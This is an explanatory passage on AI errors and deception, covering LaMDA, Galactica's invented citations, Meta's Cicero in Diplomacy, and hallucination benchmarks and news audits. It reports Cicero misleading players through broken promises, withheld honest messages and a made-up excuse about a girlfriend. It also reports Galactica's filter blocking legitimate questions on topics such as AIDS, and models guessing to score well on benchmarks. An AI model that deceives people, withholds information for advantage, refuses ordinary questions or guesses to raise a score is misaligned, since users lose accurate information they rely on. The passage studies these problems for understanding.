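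LaMDA could also attach a real web page to a wrong answer. One user asked how many apples would be left after giving away 18,371 out of 184,624. The answer is 166,253, but LaMDA replied that 6 apples were left and linked to a question on a homework website. Earlier in the same conversation, it had correctly added 1,736,271 and 284,617,183. The calculator could handle that addition directly, but the model had to turn the apple question into a calculation first.

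Another user tried to trick LaMDA by asking when Yuri Gagarin landed on the moon. LaMDA answered that Gagarin was the first person in space and that there was no evidence he had landed on the moon, and it linked to a history site. It kept to this answer when the user asked again. But when the user later asked what Gagarin had collected, LaMDA replied that he had brought back samples of moon rock. Anyone reading the conversation had just seen LaMDA correct the same mistake, so they had some reason to trust its next answer. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that their progress on accuracy was limited to simple questions of fact.

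### Blake Lemoine's conversations with LaMDA

In June 2022, The Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had come to believe that LaMDA was sentient. He had been testing it for discriminatory and hateful language. Lemoine published an edited transcript in which LaMDA described its feelings and called itself a person. Google rejected his conclusion, put him on leave and dismissed him the following month.

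Whether or not LaMDA was sentient, its conversation persuaded Lemoine that it was, even though he knew he was talking to a program and his job was to look for faults in it. Five months earlier, Thoppilan and colleagues at Google had written that people extend social expectations to machines that behave like humans, "even when explicitly aware that they are not human". They warned that this tendency could leave people open to deception or manipulation, whether deliberate or accidental.

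LaMDA's search procedure did not protect Lemoine, because Google had designed it to ignore a speaker's claims about itself. Google told crowdworkers that such claims can't be verified objectively and don't count as factual. LaMDA could therefore say, without needing a source, that it had baked three cakes last week.

That exemption is reasonable for a chatbot that plays roles, and LaMDA took on roles very easily. Google gave it one opening line, in which it introduced itself as Mount Everest, and crowdworkers then judged 91% of its messages to be in character. About 30% of its responses in that role contained facts that had no known source. In another conversation, it played a Weddell seal and explained that seals eat their fish raw. LaMDA's natural first-person talk was therefore poor evidence of anything about LaMDA itself. Readers still respond to such talk, as Lemoine did, but one engineer's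 case can't show how common that response is, especially since colleagues who chatted with LaMDA and had no such reaction did not make the news.

### How Galactica predicted a reference

Meta's 106 billion tokens of training text included encyclopedias, textbooks, code and scientific databases as well as the 48 million papers. Taylor and colleagues used only the abstract when a paper's full text was not open access, so Galactica trained without most of the methods and data from about 40 million papers, or roughly five in six. Meta also excluded psychology, economics, history, philosophy and several other fields from one large collection because of concerns about quality, along with journals whose papers had few citations.

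This selection of training data did little to make Galactica more truthful. Taylor and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about health, law, finance and other subjects. The largest Galactica model scored 26%, compared with 21% and 19% for two larger general-purpose models. Taylor and colleagues concluded that bad training data can't be the only reason language models struggle with the test. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly argues in its discussion of the public demonstration that more scientific text can make a model more fluent in scientific language without making each statement more reliable.

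The problem is clearest in Galactica's references. Meta wrote each citation in the training text as a title and an author's surname between two markers. To get a reference, a researcher ended a passage with the opening marker, and Galactica predicted the title and surname piece by piece, as it would any other text. Nothing checked the title against a list of existing papers.

In one of Meta's examples, a passage about statistical sampling already cites Bach's "On the Equivalence between Kernel Quadrature Rules and Random Feature Expansions". Galactica predicted that the next reference would be "On the Equivalence between Herding and Conditional Gradient Algorithms", also by Bach. Both papers are real. But if the model had started with the second title and finished with the end of the first, it would have produced "On the Equivalence between Herding and Random Feature Expansions". That title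 sounds just as much like Bach, and the passage would read equally well with it. A reader could not tell from its form that no such paper existed.

Taylor and colleagues tested the feature in three ways. In two tests, the model had to identify the paper that introduced a named concept, such as a method for recognising images. In the third, it had to supply the reference cited in sentences from real papers. For comparison, they ran a keyword search engine and two neural search systems on the same tasks.

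| Test | Largest Galactica model | Best search system |
|---|---|---|
| 644 machine-learning methods and datasets | 51.9% | 30.9% |
| 110 concepts from other fields | 69.1% | 17.3% |
| 1,869 references in running text | 36.6% | 8.2% |

Galactica won every comparison by a wide margin, which is good evidence for its makers' view that language models could help people explore the literature. The lowest score also understates Galactica's performance a little, because several papers can often support the same sentence, but the test accepted only the one originally cited.

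Accuracy scores don't distinguish between kinds of mistakes. A search engine may return a real but unsuitable paper, which the reader can open and reject, whereas a language model may return a paper that nobody wrote. Taylor and colleagues counted these errors separately for a smaller model with 6.7 billion parameters, which had to name the papers behind 1,705 machine-learning methods. The model's success depended on how often the paper was mentioned in the data.

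| Mentions of the correct paper | Correct | Wrong but real paper | Invented paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 31.7% | 54.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 36.3% | 34.2% | 29.5% |
| 50 to 99 | 64.8% | 25.3% | 9.9% |
| 500 or more | 78.6% | 21.4% | 0.0% |

The model invented a title more than half the time for papers with a single mention, but never for the most famous papers. This is unfortunate because readers are much less likely to notice a mistake about an obscure paper than one about a famous paper. The largest model was more accurate overall, so these percentages are not its error rates.

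Meta also tried identifying each paper by an arbitrary code instead of its title. For papers with a single mention, invented references fell to 3.5%, but the model gave the right code only 1.8% of the time and nearly always gave the code of another real paper. Meta chose titles because they produced more correct answers, and accepted the greater risk of invention. Taylor and colleagues used Galactica to suggest missing citations for their own paper, and as experts they could easily check its suggestions. They also wrote that language models in general needed a way to verify their output before anyone used them in real products.

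### Three days in public

The Galactica demonstration that opened on 15 November 2022 had no such verification. Vice reported that Michael Black, director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tried it and wrote on Twitter, "In all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative." Some references credited real researchers with papers that didn't exist. Galactica predicts an author's surname as it predicts any other text, and the most likely surname belongs to someone who works on the subject, which explains this kind of error.

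Carl Bergstrom, a biology professor at the University of Washington, also found errors, according to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*. Other users looked for absurd output. Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon (2025), in *Galactica’s dis-assemblage*, recall an encyclopedia article about bears living in space and a scientific paper on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Few readers would believe either, but the mistakes that Snoswell and Burgess described in The Conversation, where Galactica confused related algorithms, are more likely to mislead someone. They also suggested that Galactica sounds confident because published papers lean towards certainty and positive results, so a model that imitates them will sound confident whether or not it is right.

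Meta had built a filter into Galactica, but it screened for sensitive topics rather than false statements. Users who asked about racism, AIDS or queer theory got an apology and a reminder that this was a scientific language model. The filter thus blocked legitimate questions, including any about the enormous medical literature on AIDS, but let the crushed-glass paper through.

Meta took the demonstration down on 17 November, thanking people for their feedback and describing the move as a pause. Most people did not yet know that language models make things up; VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) noted that the word "hallucinations" had not yet reached the mainstream.

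When Meta withdrew the Galactica demo, it left the trained models available to researchers, and it had kept the largest one small enough to run on a single powerful server. A determined forger with the right equipment could keep using them. Only people who needed a simple web page lost access, such as students looking for a quick summary, and they were probably also the least able to spot a false one.

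### Was it dangerous?

Black wrote that Galactica "could usher in an era of deep scientific fakes", because writing grammatical science is different from doing science but readers would find the two hard to tell apart. In December, Marcus extended the warning from science to society as a whole.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, defended Galactica and was plainly annoyed by its removal, tweeting, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* (Ng, 2022) reports that he also argued that people had long worried about the misuse of language models and that it largely hadn't happened. In February 2023 he was still complaining of the "vitriol" that had greeted Galactica and of critics who claimed that "this was going to destroy the fabric of society", according to a VentureBeat article that AIPressRoom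 reposted.

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, found the work on Galactica impressive, saw exciting uses for it and asked critics to show the team more respect. But he saw a risk of large-scale fakery, and would have preferred a more thorough assessment before the demonstration, perhaps with trials for a limited group.

LeCun's argument about misuse was weak in two ways. The absence of known harm didn't count for much, because relatively few people had used fluent language models by November 2022 and a fake paper can take months to pass through peer review. More importantly, most of the complaints were not about misuse. A student who asks for a summary of an algorithm and gets the details of a different one has used the tool as Meta intended. Black, however, was making a prediction. His examples showed that Galactica could produce convincing fakes, but not that people would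 publish them or that editors would let them through. Later evidence of invented references in published work is much more relevant to that prediction than anything that happened in those three days.

Chartier-Edwards and colleagues instead trace the failure to a mismatch between the model, the way Meta promoted it and the way people used it. Galactica's website called it "a new interface to access and manipulate what we know about the universe", and LeCun advertised it as generating papers with relevant references. The technical paper was more modest, and the website included warnings about hallucination and overconfident text. Meta's own figures support this diagnosis. Galactica scored 36.6% on references in running text, while the best search system scored 8.2%. That is a good research result but far too low for a tool meant to write reference lists, so Ng could reasonably admire the research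 while Black condemned the tool.

They also make two broader arguments, for which Galactica is weaker evidence. One is that language models can't perform "strong" abduction, which means creatively forming a new hypothesis to explain a surprising fact. One model's failure in 2022 can't establish a limit on all language models, and the claim has become much harder to defend as later systems have produced original results. The other argument is that a model which organises the literature for scientists could steer them away from the lucky accidents that often lead to discoveries. Taylor and colleagues did find that smaller versions of Galactica were biased towards citing popular papers. The bias shrank as the models grew, though some remained in the largest one. A scientist who relied on such suggestions would see less of the obscure work that might contain surprises, but Galactica was public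 for only three days, too short a time to observe an effect on research.

### From examples to rates

One example is enough to prove that Galactica invented references, and its citation design explains how. But we can't infer from this how often an ordinary user would have encountered an invented reference, because people share shocking or funny answers and rarely post a correct summary. If people entered 10,000 requests and shared the ten worst answers, those ten posts could look the same whether the system had failed 100 times or 6,000 times.

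The developers' tests give rates only for the questions they chose. LaMDA's 73.2% comes from conversations in a research dataset, and people using it for homework or medical advice would have asked different questions. Galactica's citation scores cover machine learning far more thoroughly than other fields, for which Meta tested only 110 concepts.

The effect on the public is even harder to infer. We know about Galactica's mistakes because the scientists who tested it recognised them, so their posts don't show what less expert readers would have believed. Lemoine was persuaded by LaMDA's claims about itself, not by a false statement about art or arithmetic. Researchers need to fix the questions before they see the answers if they want to estimate error rates. They also need to compare readers who saw the answers with similar readers who did not, to measure how the answers affect people's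 beliefs.

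## Whether Cicero deceived its opponents

Cicero could win territory by sending a false message, whereas nobody stood to gain from Galactica's invented references. Meta reported that it had made Cicero largely honest despite this incentive, but critics who read the game transcripts called Cicero an expert liar. They disagree partly about what counts as deception and partly about how often Cicero misled people.

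### What the rules allow

Diplomacy's board is a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins outright. Equal support on both sides of an attack produces a standoff, so players usually need help from another player's army or fleet. They arrange this help in private talks before each turn. Everyone then moves at once, so players must decide whether to keep their promises before they can see whether their allies have kept theirs.

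Players are allowed to lie, but good players lie sparingly. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, explaining that each lie makes the other player less likely to trust the liar later. Honesty can therefore be good strategy, and Meta promoted Cicero with a video about "using honesty as a tactic".

### From plan to message

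Cicero's planning program predicted a player's moves by first imitating how people play, given the board and the conversation so far, and then shifting the prediction towards moves that would benefit that player. It therefore treated a promise from Germany as evidence about Germany's moves, but as weaker evidence if Germany had a lot to gain by breaking it.

Cicero then chose its own orders $a$ to maximise

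$$u(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a),$$

where $u(a)$ is the value it could expect from those orders and $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a human player would issue them after the same conversation. People usually do roughly what they have said they will do, so the second term favours keeping promises. But Bakhtin and colleagues set $\lambda$ at only 0.003. Suppose that the conversation makes the promised orders 90% likely and a surprise attack 1% likely. Keeping the promise is then worth an extra $0.003 \times \ln 90 \approx 0.0135$. If $u$ stands for a share of the final score, Cicero would break its word to gain 1.4 percentage points. The program also ignored how its messages might affect relationships later in the game, which is a human player's main reason for honesty.

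These orders became Cicero's half of the intent that the language model put into words. Cicero recomputed the intent whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played its orders from the latest version.

Meta trained Cicero's language model on nearly 13 million messages from human games, in which players sometimes lied. A player might write "I'll leave Belgium alone" and then attack Belgium. If Meta had labelled that message with the actual move, the model would have learned to write reassuring messages when Cicero planned to attack. Meta instead labelled messages with the moves that their wording implied, in this case leaving Belgium alone.

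A separate model produced the labels. Before training it, Meta removed the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest. Bakhtin and colleagues explain in their supplement that they scored each turn by how likely the next turn was to bring a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". During play, the planning program replaced the label with Cicero's real current plan so that the message would match the plan.

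But an honest message about an attack warns the victim, so Meta added a filter that estimated how each message would change the other players' behaviour and discarded those that would leave Cicero worse off. According to Zijlstra, when Cicero planned to betray someone, it drafted messages that were honest about the plan, the filter rejected them all, and Cicero sent the victim nothing. When Cicero had only annoyed a player and was still working with them, it often opened the next round of talks by apologising for not having seen their message in time. Players often accepted this excuse, which Zijlstra presumes Cicero learned from human players, who use it after a silence.

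The filter against messages that contradicted the plan caught only 65% of them in a test. The two filters together could have made false messages a larger share of what Cicero sent when it planned an attack. Suppose that it drafts 100 messages to the victim and 7 contradict the plan, as in the experts' ratings of unfiltered messages. The contradiction filter leaves two or three of those 7. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that the other filter rejects nine in ten of the 93 truthful messages because they give the attack away. About nine of them survive, so roughly a fifth of the remaining messages are false. The example shows how a system could mislead people even though no part of it was designed to do so.

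### The trial of 2022

Cicero played 40 league games against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and Marcus thought this fast format favoured the computer because it left less time for talk.

Meta didn't tell Cicero's opponents that they were playing against a machine, although the website mentioned AI research in a general notice. Bakhtin and colleagues wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and they feared that people would treat a known machine differently. In an earlier experiment without dialogue, some players had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. Meta told all the players afterwards and asked their permission to publish the conversations. Only one player had voiced a suspicion, in a chat after a game.

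These are good reasons for a blind test. Still, the players had accepted that their rivals might lie about their moves, which is different from agreeing to be misled about whether a rival was a person. Meta's researchers made the decision to mislead them about this, so it doesn't matter here whether a machine can have intentions.

### The promise about the North Sea

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined the transcripts and accused Cicero of premeditated deception, betrayal and outright lies. In their main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. It won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

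Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers at Meta, had tweeted a general explanation for its broken promises, saying that it was designed to "never intentionally backstab" but sometimes changed its mind. In a public question session in December 2022, the team's account, MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Andrew Goff, another member of the team, added that Cicero meant its messages when it sent them.

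Park and colleagues reply that a change of mind can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero made its promise to England after planning the attack with Germany. The forum post *we need to talk about cicero* points out that Cicero could technically have changed its plan between each pair of messages, but it calls this reading absurd and says what matters is whether the messages and moves worked as a deception.

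The transcript alone doesn't show whether Cicero planned the deception. Its intent could have switched to defending England and then back, or the filter could have missed a promise that contradicted the intent. A record of the intents behind each message would distinguish these possibilities. But Cicero would have misled England in every case, and a person who behaved this way would hardly be believed if they said they had changed their mind twice.

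### Lies, changes of plan and silence

Cicero made a false statement that was not a promise when a player asked where it had been after a ten-minute outage. It answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Meta's honesty training tied Cicero's messages to its planned moves, so it did nothing to prevent false claims about Cicero itself.

A broken promise may have been honest when it was made. Playing Austria, Cicero attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. It said it had expected Russia to take territory from Turkey and then betray Austria. If this was the real reason, Cicero had changed its plan in response to a perceived threat. However, the same language model had also invented a girlfriend, so its explanation is weak evidence.

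A player can mislead by omission without saying anything false. When the filter blocked every honest message, the victim kept expecting help that would not come. Cicero's silence only left that false belief in place, but its later excuse about an unseen message created a new one.

An intention to deceive is harder to establish, because it requires the speaker to say something in order to make the listener believe a falsehood. In *would ai lie to you*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist James Hendler argues that AI systems have no intentions and so can't lie in the usual sense. Park and colleagues avoid the problem by defining deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They think a system might have beliefs and goals in the sense that these best explain its behaviour, but their definition doesn't depend on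 this.

By that definition, the silences and excuses are better evidence against Cicero than the North Sea promise, which came from a single game and could have been an accident. The filter routinely withheld honest messages because they would have hurt Cicero's results, and Zijlstra says the excuse came up "quite often".

### How often Cicero broke its word

Critics chose the transcripts they quoted, so these can't show how common deception was. Meta had published Cicero's code, so Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues could run 24 new games and collect 27,665 messages for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). People filled 69 of the 168 places and copies of Cicero filled the other 99. Unlike Cicero's opponents in Meta's games, the human players knew they would face a machine.

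Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 59% of the places, so it would have won about 14 games if all players were equally skilled, and the number of wins alone exaggerates its lead. Territory is a clearer measure. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres, compared with 1.0 for people. Cicero and people did almost equally well as Italy.

Wongkamjan and colleagues looked for broken commitments using software that translated messages into game moves and compared them with the sender's final orders. To measure persuasion, they asked human players to enter their planned moves before the talks, and took Cicero's planned moves from its recorded intents. They counted an attempt to persuade as successful if the recipient adopted a suggested move that had not been in the recipient's plan.

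| Sender and recipient | Messages flagged as broken commitments | Successful persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 53 of 6,960 (0.8%) | 10.9% |
| Human to Cicero | 63 of 5,151 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 35 of 2,276 (1.5%) | 21.1% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 77 of 13,319 (0.6%) | 7.0% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people were both more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero. The result on deception is fragile. Only about half of the messages their software flagged were really broken commitments, and it missed 29% of the real ones. Cicero also wrote nearly twice as many messages per place as people did, which lowers its rate per message. Per place, the software flagged 1.3 messages from Cicero and 1.4 from people. More importantly, this method can't detect the silences that Zijlstra described, because it only examines messages that were sent.

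The gap in persuasion is larger and the software measured it more accurately, but some of it may be due to players suspecting that Cicero was a machine. By the end of a game, they were fairly good at telling which opponents were machines. They also marked 273 of their own messages to Cicero as lies, about 5% of the total, compared with 2% of their messages to other people. In 2022, opponents who took Cicero for a person may have been easier to persuade.

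People were poor judges of honesty. They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages and 7.1% of those from other people, although the software found fewer broken commitments in Cicero's. Recipients spotted five of the 45 lies that people admitted telling one another.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also tested whether Cicero needed its messages to win. They ran 180 games in which copies of Cicero played all seven countries, but only three of the copies could send messages. In a third of the games those three wrote freely, in another third the system let through only messages about moves, and in the rest it replaced their messages with random ones from old games. The better kind of real communication gained only 0.2 supply centres over random messages (with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

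Cicero's skill at planning moves therefore explains most of its success, at least against copies of itself. Games between copies can't show how much its messages influenced people, but Zijlstra's account of players forgiving it after an excuse suggests that the messages sometimes had an effect.

### General-purpose models in similar games

Marcus and his co-author doubted in 2022 that much of Cicero's design would be useful elsewhere, since even a new map would probably require retraining almost from scratch. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) later found that general-purpose language models could complete full games without special training when given a text description of the board.

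They then tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises, 35.2% on average, and Kimi K2 the largest, 51.2%. Cicero's figure of 0.8% is far lower, but it is a share of all messages, most of which contained no promise, rather than a share of promises.

The models broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's unit, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models had some grasp of the strategic drawbacks of keeping a promise, because they more often broke the promises that would most limit their freedom. Incompetence could also explain part of the pattern, because support orders are difficult to write correctly, general-purpose models often got them wrong, and the test counted a failure to act as a broken promise. Another language model did the judging, and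 repeated judgements agreed only moderately.

*SPIN-Bench* (2025) reports that more than 98% of the models' negotiation messages in Diplomacy matched their stated objectives. This doesn't contradict the promise-breaking rates, because a player can be open about wanting Belgium and still abandon an ally while pursuing it. In the same tests, most models adapted poorly to betrayals and new alliances, and OpenAI's o1 did worse when it had to negotiate.

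*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated planned deception from a change of mind by having models write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act. It classed a deception as premeditated if the plan already differed from the announcement and the model then did not do what it had announced. Groups of five played six simple games, none of them Diplomacy, for ten rounds.

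In the settings where models broke their announcements most often, they had written the deviation into their private plans more than 90% of the time. But in a game where one player must volunteer to take a loss for the group, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken announcements were premeditated. The model also generates the text of the private plan, so the plan may not reveal what produced the action.

The rate of broken announcements varied widely between games. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in one game but 61.9% in another, and Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. Some broken announcements hurt no one. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama models announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, which left the group better off. GPT-5.2 did the opposite, which left the group worse off. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) therefore records who benefits from each broken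 promise, and names automated trading and supply chains as areas where such behaviour could matter outside games.

### From the board to public knowledge

Diplomacy players accept that any message may be a trick, but someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine has not accepted that risk. The same bluff would be much worse in a medical answer. However, bluffing in a game is weak evidence that a model would also deceive people about medicine, especially when a single model's honesty can vary so much from one game to another.

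Broken promises are also easier to discover than false facts. Cicero's promises were about its own moves, so players could see within minutes whether it had kept them. To discover that a claim about a vaccine is false, somebody has to examine the evidence. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's predictions to warn players about suspicious proposals, by comparing what a player offers to do with what Cicero predicts they will do.

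The causes of error can also differ. ChatGPT attributed a study to a scientific association, but when a writer for The Scholarly Kitchen (2023) asked for the source, it returned an apology and a statement that it could find no such study. Unlike Cicero, ChatGPT was not playing a game that a false statement could help it win. Better access to documents could prevent that kind of mistake, but it would not have made Cicero's messages more candid, since Cicero already had access to the plan they left out.

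Cicero's omissions are the part of its record most relevant to public knowledge. A shop's AI assistant trained to maximise sales could describe a product's strengths accurately but leave out the safety recall, and a fact-check would find no false sentences. Bakhtin and colleagues warned that using a plan to steer messages could help to teach someone a skill or to defraud them. Experiments on political persuasion are better evidence of how persuasive later models are than Cicero's low success rate with wary players, which is weak evidence on that question.

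Honesty also depends on what a speaker stands to lose. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* describes Diplomacy programs that can make binding contracts, and examines what promotes trustworthy communication between them. Scientists have no such contracts, but they publish under their own names and can lose their reputations. In Meta's trial, players couldn't see one another's usernames during games, so a player Cicero betrayed couldn't recognise it in the next game.

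## Tests of how often ChatGPT and later chatbots are wrong

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it warned that the system sometimes gave plausible but incorrect answers and called the problem "challenging" to fix, as VentureBeat noted. One difficulty came from the sample conversations first used to train ChatGPT. The ideal answer depends on what information the model has, but the trainers wrote answers from their own knowledge. If a trainer writes down a minor poet's birthday from memory, a model without that information mainly learns to answer birthday questions with a date.

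Saying that a chatbot is "sometimes" wrong could mean one answer in a thousand or one in three. Researchers have tried to measure the error rate with benchmarks, which are large fixed sets of questions with known answers, and with audits, in which outsiders ask a deployed chatbot set questions and grade its answers. Published error rates range from 1% to 92%, largely because the tests count different things.

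### Facts that follow no pattern

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation of why errors persist. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Language models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so memorising ten thousand of them doesn't help someone work out another.

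Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half random errors, and label each one true or false. Any language model can do this in a rough way, by labelling a statement true if the model assigns it more than a certain probability. If many of the labels come out wrong, the model must also be giving too much probability to errors when it writes. Leaving out some small terms,

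$$\text{error rate in writing} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{error rate in sorting}.$$

If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, a model can only guess when sorting right dates from wrong ones, and it is wrong half the time. The formula then gives an error rate near 100% for writing the date, which makes sense because 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

The theory also predicts how often a model will face such questions. Suppose the training text states 1,000 birthdays, and 200 of these statements are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else. A method that goes back to Alan Turing then gives about a 20% chance that the next birthday statement will be about someone new. A model that answers birthday questions as often as its training text does will therefore have to guess about 20% of the time, because those people's birthdays were not in the text. Galactica's invented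 references are consistent with this theory, because they were most common for rarely mentioned papers.

This result applies to a model straight after its first stage of training. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and neither does one that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and declines the rest. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable.

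Some errors have other causes, which better models can remove. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, probably because models process text in chunks rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word and found one D, though reasoning would not have produced Kalai's birthday.

The theory has little to do with truth in the ordinary sense. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is any statement that belongs to the kind of text the model trained on. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that Wikipedia lacks, even if true, but not when it repeats one of Wikipedia's mistakes. The 2025 paper assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real training text contains plenty, so real error rates should be higher, according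 to the paper.

### Why exams reward guessing

Developers could use later training to teach a model to say it doesn't know instead of guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, and a model has a 20% chance of guessing right. Over 100 such questions, a model that guesses gets 20 points on average and makes about 80 false statements, while one that says it doesn't know gets 0 and ranks lower.

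Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing a hallucination.

Now deduct $k$ points for each wrong answer. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns, on average,

$$p - (1-p)\,k.$$

With $p = 0.2$, this is zero when $k = 0.25$, so any penalty above a quarter of a point makes it better to abstain. With a penalty of 1 point, the same guess loses 0.6 points on average. More generally, a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above $t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for a threshold of 90%.

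Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the American SAT used to have one. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to adopt them and to state the confidence threshold in each question's instructions. Otherwise developers will argue about which penalty is fair, and a model has no way to match its caution to the penalty.

The arithmetic is sound, but it is less clear how much of the guessing by real chatbots it explains. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart of GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities matched how often it was right, and afterwards they matched less well. Something in the later training therefore worsened the model's calibration, but the chart can't show that leaderboards caused this. Developers also choose what to reward in training, and they don't have to copy the scoring of a public benchmark.

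### What a hallucination rate of 59% means

At least one prominent benchmark, AA-Omniscience, now deducts points for wrong answers in its main score, because a test without a penalty encourages companies to train models that attempt every question. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares models, launched it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. At the launch, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly.

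The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guessed instead of abstaining on the questions it did not answer correctly. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

The first figure leaves out every question that GPT-6.2 Astra got right, so it does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. Three imaginary models show how much this matters.

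| Out of 100 questions | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong guesses | 24 | 2 | 48 |
| "I don't know" | 16 | 38 | 32 |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 5% | 60% |
| Share of answers given that are wrong | 29% | 3% | 71% |

Models A and C have the same hallucination rate, but C is wrong far more often. A low hallucination rate also doesn't mean that a model knows much. On Artificial Analysis's September 2026 leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, but GPT-6 Astra's main score was one point higher than Fable's.

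The same table suggests that a user of Model A gets about 12 times as many falsehoods as a user of Model B, though both models have equal knowledge. Developers seem able to change how often a model guesses separately from how much knowledge it has. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that when OpenAI moved to GPT-6 Astra in September, the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% while accuracy rose only modestly. Two months later, the rate rose to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Lack of knowledge alone can't explain such large changes, which supports the argument that guessing is partly a product of incentives.

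These questions are deliberately hard. A chatbot is much less likely to be wrong about how to boil an egg, so even Model A's 29% would overstate the error rate in everyday use. Audits are closer to everyday use in both their questions and the products they test.

### News and false claims

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC organised one of the largest audits, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about news and current affairs. They found major accuracy problems in 20% of the answers, including hallucinated details and outdated information.

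Gemini had "significant issues" in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of the other assistants. The EBU attributed this largely to poor sourcing. A missing or misleading attribution is a fault because readers can't check the claim, but it doesn't make the claim false, so the 20% figure is the better estimate of inaccuracy. The graders' jobs at broadcasters gave them expertise, but also a stake in the result, because the broadcasters' reporting competes with such answers. The EBU saw improvement since a smaller BBC study earlier that year, but warned that the results were not directly comparable.

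NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asks chatbots about claims it knows to be false. In August 2025, the ten leading chatbots returned false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year before, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Taken alone, this increase suggests that chatbots were rapidly getting worse.

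In July 2026, NewsGuard ran a more informative test with the American broadcaster NPR. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by groups aligned with them, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, such as "did this happen?", and the other assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, Russian-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, so the leading question was why Ukraine had bombed it. NewsGuard put all 30 questions to the six most popular chatbots in the United States, with web access switched on.

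NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) counted an answer as a debunk only if it opened by rejecting the false story, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was a complete failure, and anything in between was "muddled". The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All of them recognised that the story about Ukraine bombing a monastery was false.

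The muddled answers are harder to judge. When asked about a story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had overstayed in France after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had published no such report. It added in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation. Careful readers would have reached this warning, but anyone who read only the opening would have seen a false story attributed to a respectable magazine.

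### Where and how to vote

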